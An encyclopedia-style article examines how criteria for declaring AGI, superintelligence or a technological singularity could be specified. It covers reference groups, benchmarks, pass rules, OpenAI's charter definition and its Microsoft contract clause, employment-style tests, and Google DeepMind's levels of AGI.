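# Criteria for declaring artificial general intelligence or the technological singularity reached

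## What a criterion for AGI or the singularity must specify

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI with roughly human-level ability across a wide range of mental tasks. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in practically every mental task. The technological singularity is a point at which machine intelligence drives change so fast that earlier trends and forecasts no longer help predict what comes next. These definitions are too imprecise to settle whether any of the three has been reached, so researchers, companies and forecasters have written tests, which give different answers. When OpenAI suggested in September 2026 that AGI might have arrived, *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (Musser, 2026) noted that AGI had arrived several years earlier by some older definitions, while by others AI still lacked essential faculties.

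### Where the two terms came from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in a paper about war, *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), and few people noticed it. Gubrud used the term for machines that match or exceed the brain in speed and complexity, can reason with general knowledge, and can replace a human mind in nearly any industrial or military operation. They did not have to be conscious or work like a brain. This first definition was already close to an employment test, because it focused on whether machines could replace people at running a factory, flying an aircraft or planning a battle.

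The term spread from a second, independent coinage. Around 2002, the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI with the working title "Real AI". Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he thought this title too controversial and emailed friends for alternatives. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later. The book came out in the mid-2000s. *Artificial General Intelligence* (Wang, 2007) reports that about 40 researchers attended a first workshop in 2006 and that yearly conferences followed from 2008.

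Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that people used the term "artificial general intelligence" partly to criticize the field's focus on single tasks, such as the chess played by IBM's Deep Blue. They wanted to return to building broadly capable machines.

The singularity is an older idea than AGI. Ulam (1958), in *John von Neumann*, an obituary of the mathematician, recalled a conversation about accelerating technology that seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". He did not mention thinking machines in this account. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, made superhuman intelligence the defining feature of the event. Gubrud's paper uses AGI to mean a kind of machine and the singularity to mean a runaway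 acceleration that such machines might set off.

### Whom to compare with, and on what

Aguilera Briones (2026) points out in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that the definition "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" does not specify which humans, which tasks, or what conditions of access and effort.

A criterion must specify a reference group, the people with whom the machine is compared, such as typical adults, skilled workers, or the best experts. This choice greatly affects how hard the criterion is to meet. Most adults cannot read an X-ray, so a machine can beat the typical adult at radiology and still be useless in a hospital. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind proposal for grading AI systems, avoids this problem by comparing a machine only with adults who have the skill in question. For English writing, that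 means adults who are literate and fluent in English.

When a test covers many fields, this repair sets a standard, "human-level in every field", that is well above the level of any human. No actual person matches the median doctor at medicine, the median lawyer at law and the median accountant at accounting. *What is AGI?*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a set of vocational exams for economically important jobs as its preferred test, but says it is doubtful that any single human could pass them all.

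*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) rejects "human-level" as a basis for a theoretical definition because people differ too much and nobody has specified the tasks, the way to combine abilities or the resources allowed. This objection is right about the phrase on its own. A test that defines these details avoids the objection, but it is then only one of many possible tests.

Coverage is the set of tasks, abilities or occupations that a test includes. Wang distinguishes four meanings of "general": a system might be able to solve all problems (a goal that, he says, no AGI researcher has proposed), solve all problems that humans can solve, solve all computable problems, or try any problem it can represent. Much of the current argument about language models relies on the second meaning. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that a yardstick built around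 human abilities is not general. This seems fair as a point about the word, but it does not help much in judging a machine, since the same paper rejects "anything computable" as infeasible, and human scores exist only for human tasks.

A criterion must also specify which human tasks count. In the "coffee test", one proposal that MIRI describes, a robot must enter an unfamiliar American house and work out how to make coffee. A language model without a body fails this test. That failure would not matter to Morris and colleagues, because they treat physical skill as an addition to generality, not a requirement. Mitchell's history suggests that common definitions dropped physical tasks partly because it had become obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects.

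### Benchmarks and the conditions of a test

Much of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring method that researchers use to compare AI systems. During a test, the model runs inside a harness, the software that supplies its tools, memory and instructions.

A model's benchmark score can depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects the model to the test. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports two scores for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. The benchmark was ARC-AGI-3, which places models in unfamiliar interactive environments without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. Both scores are correct, but the first is closer to a measurement of the model alone, while the second measures the model together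 with software fitted to it. A criterion of "95% on ARC-AGI-3" that did not specify the harness would not settle whether Astra had met it.

Required reliability is another such setting. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article in the Chinese business press, puts the time GPT-6 can work independently at 12 hours if it must succeed half the time, and at 70 minutes, about a tenth as long, if it must succeed 80% of the time.

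A full specification would also limit the cost and the amount of human help, and establish whether several systems may share the work. A company could do very well by entering separate programs for chess, protein structures and translation. MIRI calls such a bundle a "Kludge AI" and says it would not be generally intelligent, because it could not necessarily apply what it learned in one domain to another. A language model that calls on specialized programs when needed is harder to classify.

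Even a clean score needs interpreting. The bar exam is useful because a person who passes it can usually do other things that lawyers do. Mitchell warns that this may not be true of a machine with the same score, whose training data may have included similar questions.

Benchmarks also become saturated, meaning that the best systems score so high that the benchmark no longer distinguishes between them. Leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organization RAND. A saturated benchmark still shows a system's minimum level of ability, but measuring ability beyond that level requires a harder test. This is one reason the bar for AGI seems to keep moving.

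### Pass rules and uneven abilities

A pass rule says how to combine results into a verdict. The choice of rule matters because AI systems have an uneven ability profile, performing far above human level at some tasks and below it at others. The Chinese commentator 吴 (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* ("When has AGI really arrived?"), lists GPT-6 Astra's scores as 97.6% on the hardest tier of the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, 72.6% on operating a computer, 59.3% on complex professional tasks and 41.4% on office workflows. The scores vary widely, but averaging them would mean little because they do not share a scale, and full marks may be much harder to reach on one benchmark than on another.

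The spread of a system's scores across fields can affect the verdict. Suppose a test scores systems from 0 to 100 in five fields, with 70 as the level of a competent professional. System A gets 98 in mathematics, 95 in programming, 90 in law, 85 in medicine and 22 in running a small shop. System B gets 75 in all five.

| Way of combining the five scores | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 78 (pass) | 75 (pass) |
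| Geometric mean | 69 (fail) | 75 (pass) |
| Harmonic mean | 56 (fail) | 75 (pass) |
| Lowest field | 22 (fail) | 75 (pass) |

Judged by its average score, A is AGI and the better of the two systems. If AGI requires a score of at least 70 in every field, A falls far short, and further progress in mathematics or law cannot bring it closer.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, treats these rules as settings of a single formula. For scores $s_1, \dots, s_n$ the generalized mean is

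$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

At $p = 1$ this is the ordinary average. As $p$ falls, weak scores count for more. The formula approaches the geometric mean as $p$ approaches 0, gives the harmonic mean at $p = -1$, and approaches the lowest score as $p$ goes to minus infinity. B's column never changes because its scores are all equal, so the choice of pass rule matters only when scores are uneven.

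Fourati applied the formula to published scores for GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model, on ten mental abilities. The arithmetic mean was 58%, the geometric mean 16% and the harmonic mean 0%. The score does fall sharply under the stricter means, but the 16% mostly reflects how Fourati chose to handle a zero. GPT-5 had scored zero on storing long-term memories, which would have made the geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaced that score with a tiny constant. A constant a thousand times larger would have roughly doubled the result.

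Fourati defends the strict rule by arguing that abilities depend on one another. Reasoning needs working memory and learning needs durable memory, so strength in one ability cannot make up for a gap in another. This argument is persuasive when the fields being tested are basic mental abilities. It is weaker when they are professions, because a system, like a person, may be an excellent doctor and still be very bad at running a shop.

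Strict rules also get harder to meet as coverage grows. A breadth-of-expertise test, for example, requires a single system to reach expert level in all or nearly all fields. If the test required a pass in every one of fifty fields, a system with an independent 98% chance of passing in each would pass overall only 36% of the time. A single badly designed exam could also fail a system that deserved to pass.

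### What a pass or a failure proves

A system that fails a necessary condition for AGI is not AGI, while meeting a sufficient condition is enough to show that it is. Most proposed tests provide only evidence, which makes it more or less likely that a system is AGI but doesn't prove it either way.

People have confused evidence of general intelligence with a sufficient condition for it before. MIRI recalls that in 1958 Allen Newell and his colleagues, among the founders of AI, wrote that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellectual endeavor. As late as 1976, the statistician I. J. Good thought a program of grandmaster strength would bring machine ultra-intelligence very close. Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, but it could only play chess. Grandmaster chess was not sufficient, and it was much weaker evidence than it had seemed,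 because a program could reach that level by a narrow route that few people had foreseen.

Whether a criterion for AGI requires grandmaster-level chess depends on the reference group. Hardly any adults are grandmasters, so a comparison with typical adults does not require it, but a test that demands expert ability in every field, including chess, does.

Morris and colleagues make a similar point about five tasks that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed, including understanding a novel and cooking in an arbitrary kitchen. Failing some of these tasks may show that a system is not an AGI, but it is unclear whether passing all five would be enough. Any short list has this weakness once it is public, because developers can work on the listed tasks and neglect the broader abilities those tasks were meant to represent.

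A criterion must also specify who judges and what kind of evidence counts. Morris and colleagues accept a demonstration that a system can do the tasks. They do not require its use in the real economy, because laws or public unease could prevent a capable system from being deployed. Others may reasonably want evidence from actual work, because systems have often performed worse in practice than their benchmark scores suggested.

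Aguilera Briones proposes that every criterion state who wrote it, who certifies a pass, who may revise it and who profits from the verdict. He then tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many mental tasks. He judged it against several families of definition using evidence from 2024 and 2025, and only the definitions based on task performance supported it. He chose the definitions and did the scoring alone, so the result is better read as a worked example than as a finding.

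### AGI without a singularity, and the reverse

AGI is a level of ability, while the singularity concerns the speed of change, so AGI could arrive without a singularity following. AI can set off an explosive rise in its own abilities only if its work on software and chips feeds back strongly enough into the next round of AI. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* treats the strength of this feedback as an open question. If each advance makes the next one harder to find, and the difficulty grows faster than AI adds research effort, human-level machines would bring steady progress rather than an explosion.

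Society may also be slow to put such machines to use. Sarma and colleagues therefore distinguish technical capability, deployment and the transformation of society. They cite a survey in which AI researchers' median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while their median for full automation of labor was 2116. Changes in wording alone moved answers by ten to fifteen years, so the 69-year gap is weak evidence about deployment, but it shows how far apart experts can place two milestones that sound alike. 吴 reports that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy expects AGI to blend into existing growth so smoothly that nobody will find the bend in the growth curve afterwards.

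Several meanings of "singularity" leave AGI out. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) collects nine meanings from the literature. Some are about machine minds, but others describe accelerating technology in general, a crisis brought on by growing complexity, or the inflexion point at which growth begins to slow. The best-known popular definition, from Ray Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* (quoted in Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?*), describes a future period of technological change so rapid that it transforms human life irreversibly. That definition does not mention AGI, although AGI matters a great deal to Kurzweil's forecast.

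Yudkowsky (2007) sorted the main meanings of "singularity" into three schools and observed that their strong versions conflict. One holds that technology follows smooth exponential curves, so forecasters can date future inventions with fair precision. Another, which he traces to Vinge, holds that nobody can predict what happens after smarter-than-human minds appear. A smooth curve that continued well past that point would confirm the first school's singularity and count against the second's. The inflexion point is also hard to identify when it happens, because growth has to slow for a while before anyone can tell the change from a temporary dip. Anyone who announces a singularity therefore has to name the quantity that is changing, the earlier trend it has broken from, and how large and lasting the break must be.

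## OpenAI's definition and its contract with Microsoft

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Under this definition, only performance at paid work matters, not reasoning, learning or consciousness. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, a major investor, used nearly the same wording, so for almost seven years some of Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology depended on whether AGI had been reached.

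### Most of what?

The charter does not specify how to measure "most". The measure could be tasks, whole jobs, hours worked or wages paid, and the same machine can meet the definition on one measure and fail it on another. A hypothetical economy might have 100 workers who together do 100 kinds of task.

| Work | Kinds of task | Workers | Average wage | Total wages | Machine does it better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
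| Records and customer messages | 45 | 40 | $40,000 | $1.6 million | Yes |
| Writing, programming, analysis | 20 | 15 | $80,000 | $1.2 million | Yes |
| Care, building, repair | 20 | 25 | $60,000 | $1.5 million | No |
| Management and negotiation | 15 | 20 | $130,000 | $2.6 million | No |

The machine is better than people at 65 of the 100 kinds of task. If everyone works the same hours, those tasks take up 55% of all hours worked. But they account for only $2.8 million of the $6.9 million paid in wages, or 41%. The machine is therefore AGI if work is measured by tasks or hours, but not if it is measured by wages.

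Counting whole jobs could be even stricter, because a job is a bundle of tasks. If every clerk and programmer in this economy occasionally has to negotiate with an angry client, the machine cannot completely take over any job.

Wages seem to be the closest measure of "economically valuable" work, since a count of tasks gives filing a form the same weight as running a hospital. But once software does bookkeeping cheaply, bookkeeping makes up very little of the wage bill, and most wages go to whatever people still do better. Machines could therefore keep improving for decades and never do "most" of the work as measured by current wages. Using the wages of a fixed base year would avoid this, but the charter doesn't name one.

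In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents projects that human professionals had already completed. The best agent, Manus, finished 2.5% of the projects to an acceptable standard, but those projects made up only 1.2% of the total value ($1,720 of $143,991). Grok 4 completed a larger share of projects than GPT-5 but earned less, $858 against $1,180. These differences each rest on a handful of projects and may be luck, but they show that the choice between counting projects and counting money matters outside invented economies.

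### Physical work, and which humans

The charter does not exclude physical work. Read literally, "economically valuable work" includes nursing, farming and plumbing, so a language model without a body is far from meeting the definition. Many people read it more narrowly. Fortune (2025), for example, paraphrased it as covering "cognitive tasks". Under that reading, care, building and repair no longer count in the invented economy, and the machine's share of wages rises from 41% to 52%, which is enough to meet the definition.

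The word "humans" is just as open to interpretation. For paid work, the natural comparison is with people who hold the job, but that could mean the typical engineer or the best one. "Outperform" requires more than matching humans, but the definition doesn't specify whether the machine has to do better on quality, speed or cost. A machine that drafts slightly worse contracts for a thousandth of the price might take most of a law firm's business.

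The part of the definition that people most often overlook is "highly autonomous". It excludes a system that does excellent work only while a professional breaks up the job, checks each step and corrects the errors. The definition does not specify how much supervision would disqualify a system, and human employees are supervised too.

An older copy of OpenAI's *About* page defines AGI more loosely, as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". This definition concerns intelligence, so a system could meet it even if no employer could use it.

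### The contract from 2019 to 2023

OpenAI announced its partnership with Microsoft in July 2019, and said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) traced the partnership's AGI clause through OpenAI's public statements. By his account, the clause would void Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if AGI was achieved.

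The contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to TechYes' *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the 36-page agreement defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". The only real change from the charter is that "system" is singular. The charter's plural could include a collection of specialized programs that together cover most work, while the contract's wording fits a single system better.

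This version would have accepted evidence that AI outperformed humans at most paid work, but it did not specify how much evidence was enough. Fortune reports that until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide that AGI had been reached. OpenAI therefore stood to gain from declaring AGI, since doing so could end or change Microsoft's rights. Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare it too early.

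A later agreement between the two companies, made in 2023, added a financial criterion. The news site The Information reported its terms in December 2024. According to the passage Willison quotes, AGI would be reached only when OpenAI had systems with "the ability to generate" the maximum total profits due to its earliest investors, including Microsoft. Those profits came to about $100 billion.

The words "only when" in the reported terms make $100 billion in profit a necessary condition for AGI, though many people took it to be the whole definition. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes the profit condition as an addition to the older wording about commercially valuable work. On that reading, a profitable chatbot that could not do most work would not have counted as AGI, and neither would a machine that outdid people at every job but could not produce the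 required profit. The condition makes sense as protection for investors, because it kept OpenAI from using a declaration of AGI to leave the deal before its early backers had some prospect of being paid in full.

The phrase "ability to generate" also means that OpenAI did not have to earn the money first. The evidence would have been a financial forecast based on assumptions about prices, customers and computing costs, and honest accountants could disagree about those by enough to change the result by tens of billions of dollars.

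### Why profit is a poor sign of ability

Oil and advertising companies have made more than $100 billion in profit without building anything like AGI. An AI company could do the same with one very popular product, such as a coding assistant, even if its models couldn't manage a warehouse or negotiate a lease.

The reverse error, in which a company builds AGI but doesn't reach the profit threshold, seems at least as likely. Competition can push profit close to zero however good the product is. If three companies build equally capable systems and undercut one another, most of the benefit goes to their customers. According to The Decoder, OpenAI was running at a loss when the terms came out and did not expect an annual profit before 2029. Its models could have improved enormously in the meantime without bringing the company any closer to the threshold.

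The size of the threshold also came from finance. It was the total early investors could claim, so different investment terms would have produced a different date for AGI with the same machines. Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that Microsoft, in planning documents from early 2023, aimed for a return of $92 billion on its early investments.

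Money can be useful evidence, because it is harder to fool customers who pay for finished work year after year than to game a benchmark. But a criterion based on that evidence should count the human work that customers have handed over to machines, since a developer's profit is only an indirect and noisy indicator of it.

### The expert panel and the end of the AGI condition

On October 28, 2025, the two companies changed the procedure. Under the terms that OpenAI (2025) published, OpenAI would still make the declaration, but an independent expert panel would then have to verify it. Several things depended on the result:

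- Microsoft's exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology, and its exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models to other developers through its Azure cloud service, would last until AGI.
- OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first.
- Microsoft's rights to models and products would run through 2032 in any case, and would include models built after AGI.

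Verification would therefore have cost Microsoft less than under the original clause. It would have lost exclusivity and income but kept the products.

The panel was an improvement because OpenAI could no longer be the only judge of its own claim. But it left the decision to a process that outsiders could not inspect. The Decoder pointed out that the companies had published no clear definition of AGI, no criteria for the panel and no names of its members. In effect, any evidence that persuaded the panel would have been enough. A panel that counted tasks and a panel that counted wages could have applied the charter faithfully and still reached opposite verdicts on the machine in the table above.

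OpenAI's leaders did not treat AGI as a precise term either. Sam Altman, the chief executive, called it "not a super useful term" in August 2025. The Decoder noted that this was two months before he signed a deal that depended on it. On February 27, 2026, the companies said in a joint statement that the contractual definition and the process were unchanged.

Two months later, new terms removed most or all of the condition. OpenAI (2026) announced on April 27 that it would continue to share revenue with Microsoft through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" and up to a total cap. GeekWire cites a report that the cap is $38 billion. Microsoft keeps its license to models and products through 2032, but the license is no longer exclusive.

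The announcement does not mention AGI. Willison inferred from the phrase about technology progress that the clause no longer applied, and Directions on Microsoft (2026) reached the same conclusion. They are clearly right about the payments and the exclusivity. But the announcement does not cover Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods, which the panel could also have ended, so the old condition may still apply to those rights.

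Altman also rewrote OpenAI's principles in 2026, and heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) found less emphasis on AGI in them than in the 2018 charter. By the time OpenAI suggested in September that AGI might have arrived, the published terms of its contract with Microsoft no longer tied any payment to whether it had. This change removed a financial motive for declaring AGI early, but also the only announced procedure that would have required anyone outside OpenAI to check the claim.

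### Putting the machine to work

The AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed a more direct approach, the "employment test", in his 2005 paper *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* To pass, AI programs must be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do for pay. Until then, the share of these jobs that machines can do acceptably is a measure of progress.

Nilsson's test specifies a unit, the job, and a standard, acceptable work, both of which OpenAI's definition leaves open. A full pass requires machines to do more than the charter's "most" jobs, but they do not have to outperform people. Unlike the charter, the test also gives a number long before a full pass.

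Nobody can test a machine in every occupation, so someone has to choose a sample. In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), the AI researcher and educator Andrew Ng leaves that choice to a judge. He calls his version of the test the Turing-AGI Test, after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a human in a text conversation.

The test subject is either a machine or a skilled professional. Each gets a computer with internet access and ordinary software, such as a web browser and a video calling app. The judge designs a task that lasts several days and does not reveal it in advance. In Ng's example, the subject first trains as a call center operator and then takes calls, with feedback along the way. The machine passes if it does the task as well as a skilled human.

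The secrecy keeps developers from tuning their models to the test, as they can with a published list of tasks. Ng also wants to avoid a weakness of Turing's original test. In the Loebner Prize, a competition that ran Turing's test, imitating human typing errors helped programs fool the judges, but it would not be enough to get a program through three days of work in a call center.

Ng's test, which involves several days of work with feedback, also measures whether a system can learn a job from instruction and correction, which most benchmarks don't. But it deliberately excludes physical work, and it requires the machine to match a professional, while OpenAI's charter sets the standard at outperforming humans.

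Ng's proposal does not specify how many jobs the judge should test. Passing in one job proves very little about "most" jobs. Even a short series would be informative if the judge picked remote jobs at random, because a system able to do only half of them would pass five in a row about 3% of the time. The test would be much harder if the judge looked for weak spots, since the system could fail because of a single unusual job. Ng seems to want the judge to have that freedom, and he says it would be good if every current system failed, because this would reduce the hype around AGI.

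### Benchmarks built from paid work

Researchers have also built fixed tests from real professional work. These tests are easier to repeat than Ng's and provide most of the numbers now available.

GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark, takes its tasks from 44 occupations. According to *ShellBench* (2026), experts compare a model's output with a professional's without knowing which is which. The Remote Labor Index of Mazeika and colleagues contains 240 projects, such as animations, floor plans and data visualizations. Most came from freelancers, and the original workers took 29 hours on average to complete a project. Human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's version as the commissioned work.

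*AutomationBench* (Shepard and Salimans, 2026) tests agents on routine office workflows based on patterns from Zapier, a platform for connecting business software. The agents work across simulated applications such as customer databases, inboxes and calendars, where some records are irrelevant or misleading. A program then checks whether the right data ended up in the right places.

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest of these tests, with 1,490 tasks in 55 fields. More than 250 experts helped build it, many by contributing finished projects that had taken them days or weeks. Scripts do nearly all of the grading by comparing the agent's files with the expert's.

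| Benchmark | Coverage, in Sun and colleagues' 55 fields | Best published result found | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | 16 | Near parity with professionals | 2025 |
| Remote Labor Index | 14 | 2.5% of projects | October 2025 |
| AutomationBench | Not mapped (six business areas) | Below 10% of the maximum | April 2026 |
| Agents' Last Exam | 55 | 24.0% of public tasks | June 2026 |

The first two rows differ widely, although both results come from the same autumn. Mazeika and colleagues, who describe the GDPval result as near parity, attribute the gap to the kind of task. They say that GDPval concentrates on activities that many professions share, such as writing, web search and administration. The projects in their Remote Labor Index are longer and include a lot of design, audio and video. Agents often handed in work that was poor (46% of deliverables) or incomplete (36%), including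 eight-second videos where the client had asked for eight minutes. In 2025, someone who saw only GDPval could have thought that OpenAI's definition was nearly satisfied, while someone who saw only the Remote Labor Index would have thought it decades away.

OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running the model GPT-5.5, scored the 24.0% in Agents' Last Exam. The same combination scores 82% on Terminal-Bench, a well-known test of command-line work, so success with software did not carry over to other professions. Sun and colleagues examined the failures of another agent, Anthropic's Claude Code with the model Opus 4.7, and found that about three quarters came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach. The agents lacked professional know-how more than the ability to operate a computer.

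Sun and colleagues sort the public tasks into three overlapping groups. On the easiest, Codex fully completed 38.1% of the tasks, although its average score with partial credit was 64.7 out of 100. On the hardest, no agent fully completed more than one task in 38. The charter's phrase "highly autonomous" favors counting only fully completed tasks. A draft that is two-thirds right may save a day for a professional who will finish the job, but a client who receives it directly has a spreadsheet with errors in it.

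These scores probably understate what AI could do by December 2026, because they all predate GPT-6 Astra. 吴 lists scores for that model on professional and office work that are well above most of the figures in the table. The newer scores may come from easier tests, so they cannot simply replace the older results, but the 2.5% from October 2025 is out of date as a measure of the current state of automation.

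If a new model scored 90% on all four benchmarks, Sun and colleagues would take this as a sign that AI was ready to do the underlying work in industry. Mazeika and colleagues are more careful about their own index, warning that an AI with a perfect score could still do worse than people at work it leaves out, including tutoring, which involves dealing with clients, and project management, which involves working in a team. Their caution seems right. Agents' Last Exam also leaves out sectors whose core work is not digital, so no score on it could show that a machine outperforms nurses or electricians.

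The pass marks also differ from the charter's. In the Remote Labor Index, an AI deliverable succeeds if it is as good as the human one. In Agents' Last Exam, it must meet a standard derived from an expert's finished work, and the main results do not include a pass rate for other experts under the agents' five-hour limit. A human professional might also fail some of these tasks, so neither a low score nor a high one proves whether the machine is worse or better than people.

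Reliability deserves more attention than it gets. An employee who prepared the accounts correctly only three times out of four would soon lose the job. *ShellBench* notes that *APEX-Agents* (2026), a set of 480 tasks from banking, consulting and law, reports a measure that counts only the tasks an agent gets right on all eight attempts. If errors are independent, a system that succeeds on 90% of attempts would get all eight right only 43% of the time.

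The largest obstacle is still the sample of tasks. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) compared agent benchmarks with the work people are employed to do and found that management and legal work were substantially underrepresented, even though both are highly digitized and economically important. In the invented economy, management and negotiation had the fewest tasks but the largest share of wages. If benchmark designers continue to neglect such work, a system could do very well on their tests without it being clear whether it meets the wage-based version of OpenAI's definition.

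## Google DeepMind's levels of AGI

OpenAI's definition sets a single threshold for AGI. In a 2023 paper, Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind instead sorted AI systems into levels by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they can handle. One co-author, Shane Legg, had suggested the name "artificial general intelligence" two decades earlier. People at the lab have since proposed several other standards for AGI, some much harder to meet than others.

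### Six principles

Morris and colleagues compared nine earlier definitions and tests, from Turing's imitation game to OpenAI's charter, and drew six principles from them. One is that a definition should concern what a system can do, not how it does it, so consciousness and brain-like processing are irrelevant. Another is that it should require both generality and performance. The AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig had argued in 2023 that chatbots were already AGI because they could take on so many kinds of task. Morris and colleagues disagreed because a system that attempts any mathematics problem but often gets it wrong is general but doesn't perform well enough.

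"Levels of AGI" recommends testing for AGI with mental tasks, including metacognitive ones. These involve managing one's own thinking, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. A general system needs these abilities because its developers can't prepare it for every use. The paper also recommends tasks that resemble things people value in real life, even if this makes them harder to grade automatically. Under its criteria, a system can qualify by demonstrating the abilities without being deployed. Finally, the paper recommends that a definition mark stages on the way to AGI, as the car industry does with its levels of driving automation.

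The definition in OpenAI's charter satisfies some of these principles. It doesn't depend on how a system works, and it uses economic value, which people can at least measure. But Morris and colleagues point out that artistic creativity and emotional intelligence may have no clear economic value. They also rate autonomy, which OpenAI includes in its definition, on a separate scale, from a tool under full human control to an agent that acts alone. The owners of a very capable system may have good reasons to supervise it closely, and doing so doesn't make it less capable.

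### The levels and their percentiles

The levels rank systems by performance, which is how well they do tasks compared with people. Generality is the range of tasks on which a system reaches a given level of performance. Each level has a narrow version, for one task or a clearly limited set, and a general version, for a wide range of mental tasks.

| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples in 2023 |
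|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator | Crowds of human workers hired online |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | None |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4: Exceptional (at first "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
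| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None |

A general system must reach the percentile for its level on most mental tasks. It may do better on some, so a Competent AGI could be superhuman at chess. A general system at Level 5 is a superintelligence.

Morris and colleagues equate the usual idea of AGI with Level 2, "Competent AGI", which they think may bring rapid social change. They place OpenAI's definition at Level 4, which seems to be a strict reading of the company's charter. If the standard is the typical worker, the definition belongs nearer Level 2.

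In most cases nobody had measured the percentiles, so they are less exact than they look. Morris and colleagues call their placements approximate. They rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because it made better pictures than most people can draw, but by their own rule they should have compared it with people who have the skill. DALL-E 2 sometimes drew hands with the wrong number of fingers, and it might have been rated a level or two lower if compared with professional illustrators.

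### Where current systems stand

In September 2023, Morris and colleagues judged the best language models Competent at a few tasks, such as short essays and simple programming. On most others, including mathematics and getting facts right, the models were still Emerging, so they rated the models Level 1 overall.

The lab's latest placement of current AI appears to be in *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Legg also co-wrote. They use "AGI" to mean Competent AGI (Level 2) and describe current models as "already superhuman in many respects (but not yet general enough)". In their view, then, general AI was still below Level 2, even though they list AI-made mathematical proofs among the achievements of 2026. Aguilera Briones (2026) also reports the Emerging rating, but takes it from the older paper.

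The Emerging level now covers a very wide range of ability, because progress in a system's strong areas alone does not raise its level. It includes the ChatGPT of 2023, which was unreliable at school mathematics, and apparently also models that do original mathematical research.

Genewein and colleagues also set a higher threshold for superintelligence in the newer report. It must outperform large groups of experts on virtually all tasks, rather than just every individual human as in the 2023 paper. Their example is tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. They fix the year because better tools make people more capable, and without a fixed year, humans could in theory match a superintelligence by building one and asking it for the answer. They would place a system that performs at expert level across a broad set of tasks,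 but no higher, between AGI and superintelligence.

### No task list and no pass mark

Morris and colleagues did not write a test for their levels. They leave open which tasks count, what share of them a system must master, and whether some tasks, such as learning a new skill, should be compulsory. They thought designing a test was too complex for one paper and wanted people from other organizations and disciplines to take part. They recommend a "living benchmark" to which testers would keep adding tasks.

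"Levels of AGI" varies in how it describes the share of tasks a system must pass. It requires a general system to reach its level on "most" tasks, and it counts a system that passes "the majority" of the future benchmark as general for practical purposes. But it also predicts that the required share will be very high, though probably below 100%, since individual people are inconsistent too.

These phrases can lead to different verdicts. For example, on a benchmark of 1,000 tasks, a system might match the 50th percentile of skilled adults on 920 tasks, the 90th on 700 and the 99th on 400, and do at least as well as an unskilled person on all 1,000.

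| Share of tasks required | Rating |
|---|---|
| More than half | Expert AGI |
| 90% | Competent AGI |
| 95% | Emerging AGI |

Depending on the rule, the same system is either well past the usual idea of AGI or short of it. Morris and colleagues make a negative verdict easier to reach. They write that finding tasks that people can typically do and the system cannot is enough to show that it is not an AGI at a given level. If ordinary people can do even a few of the 80 tasks on which this system falls short, a critic could reject it whatever the pass mark.

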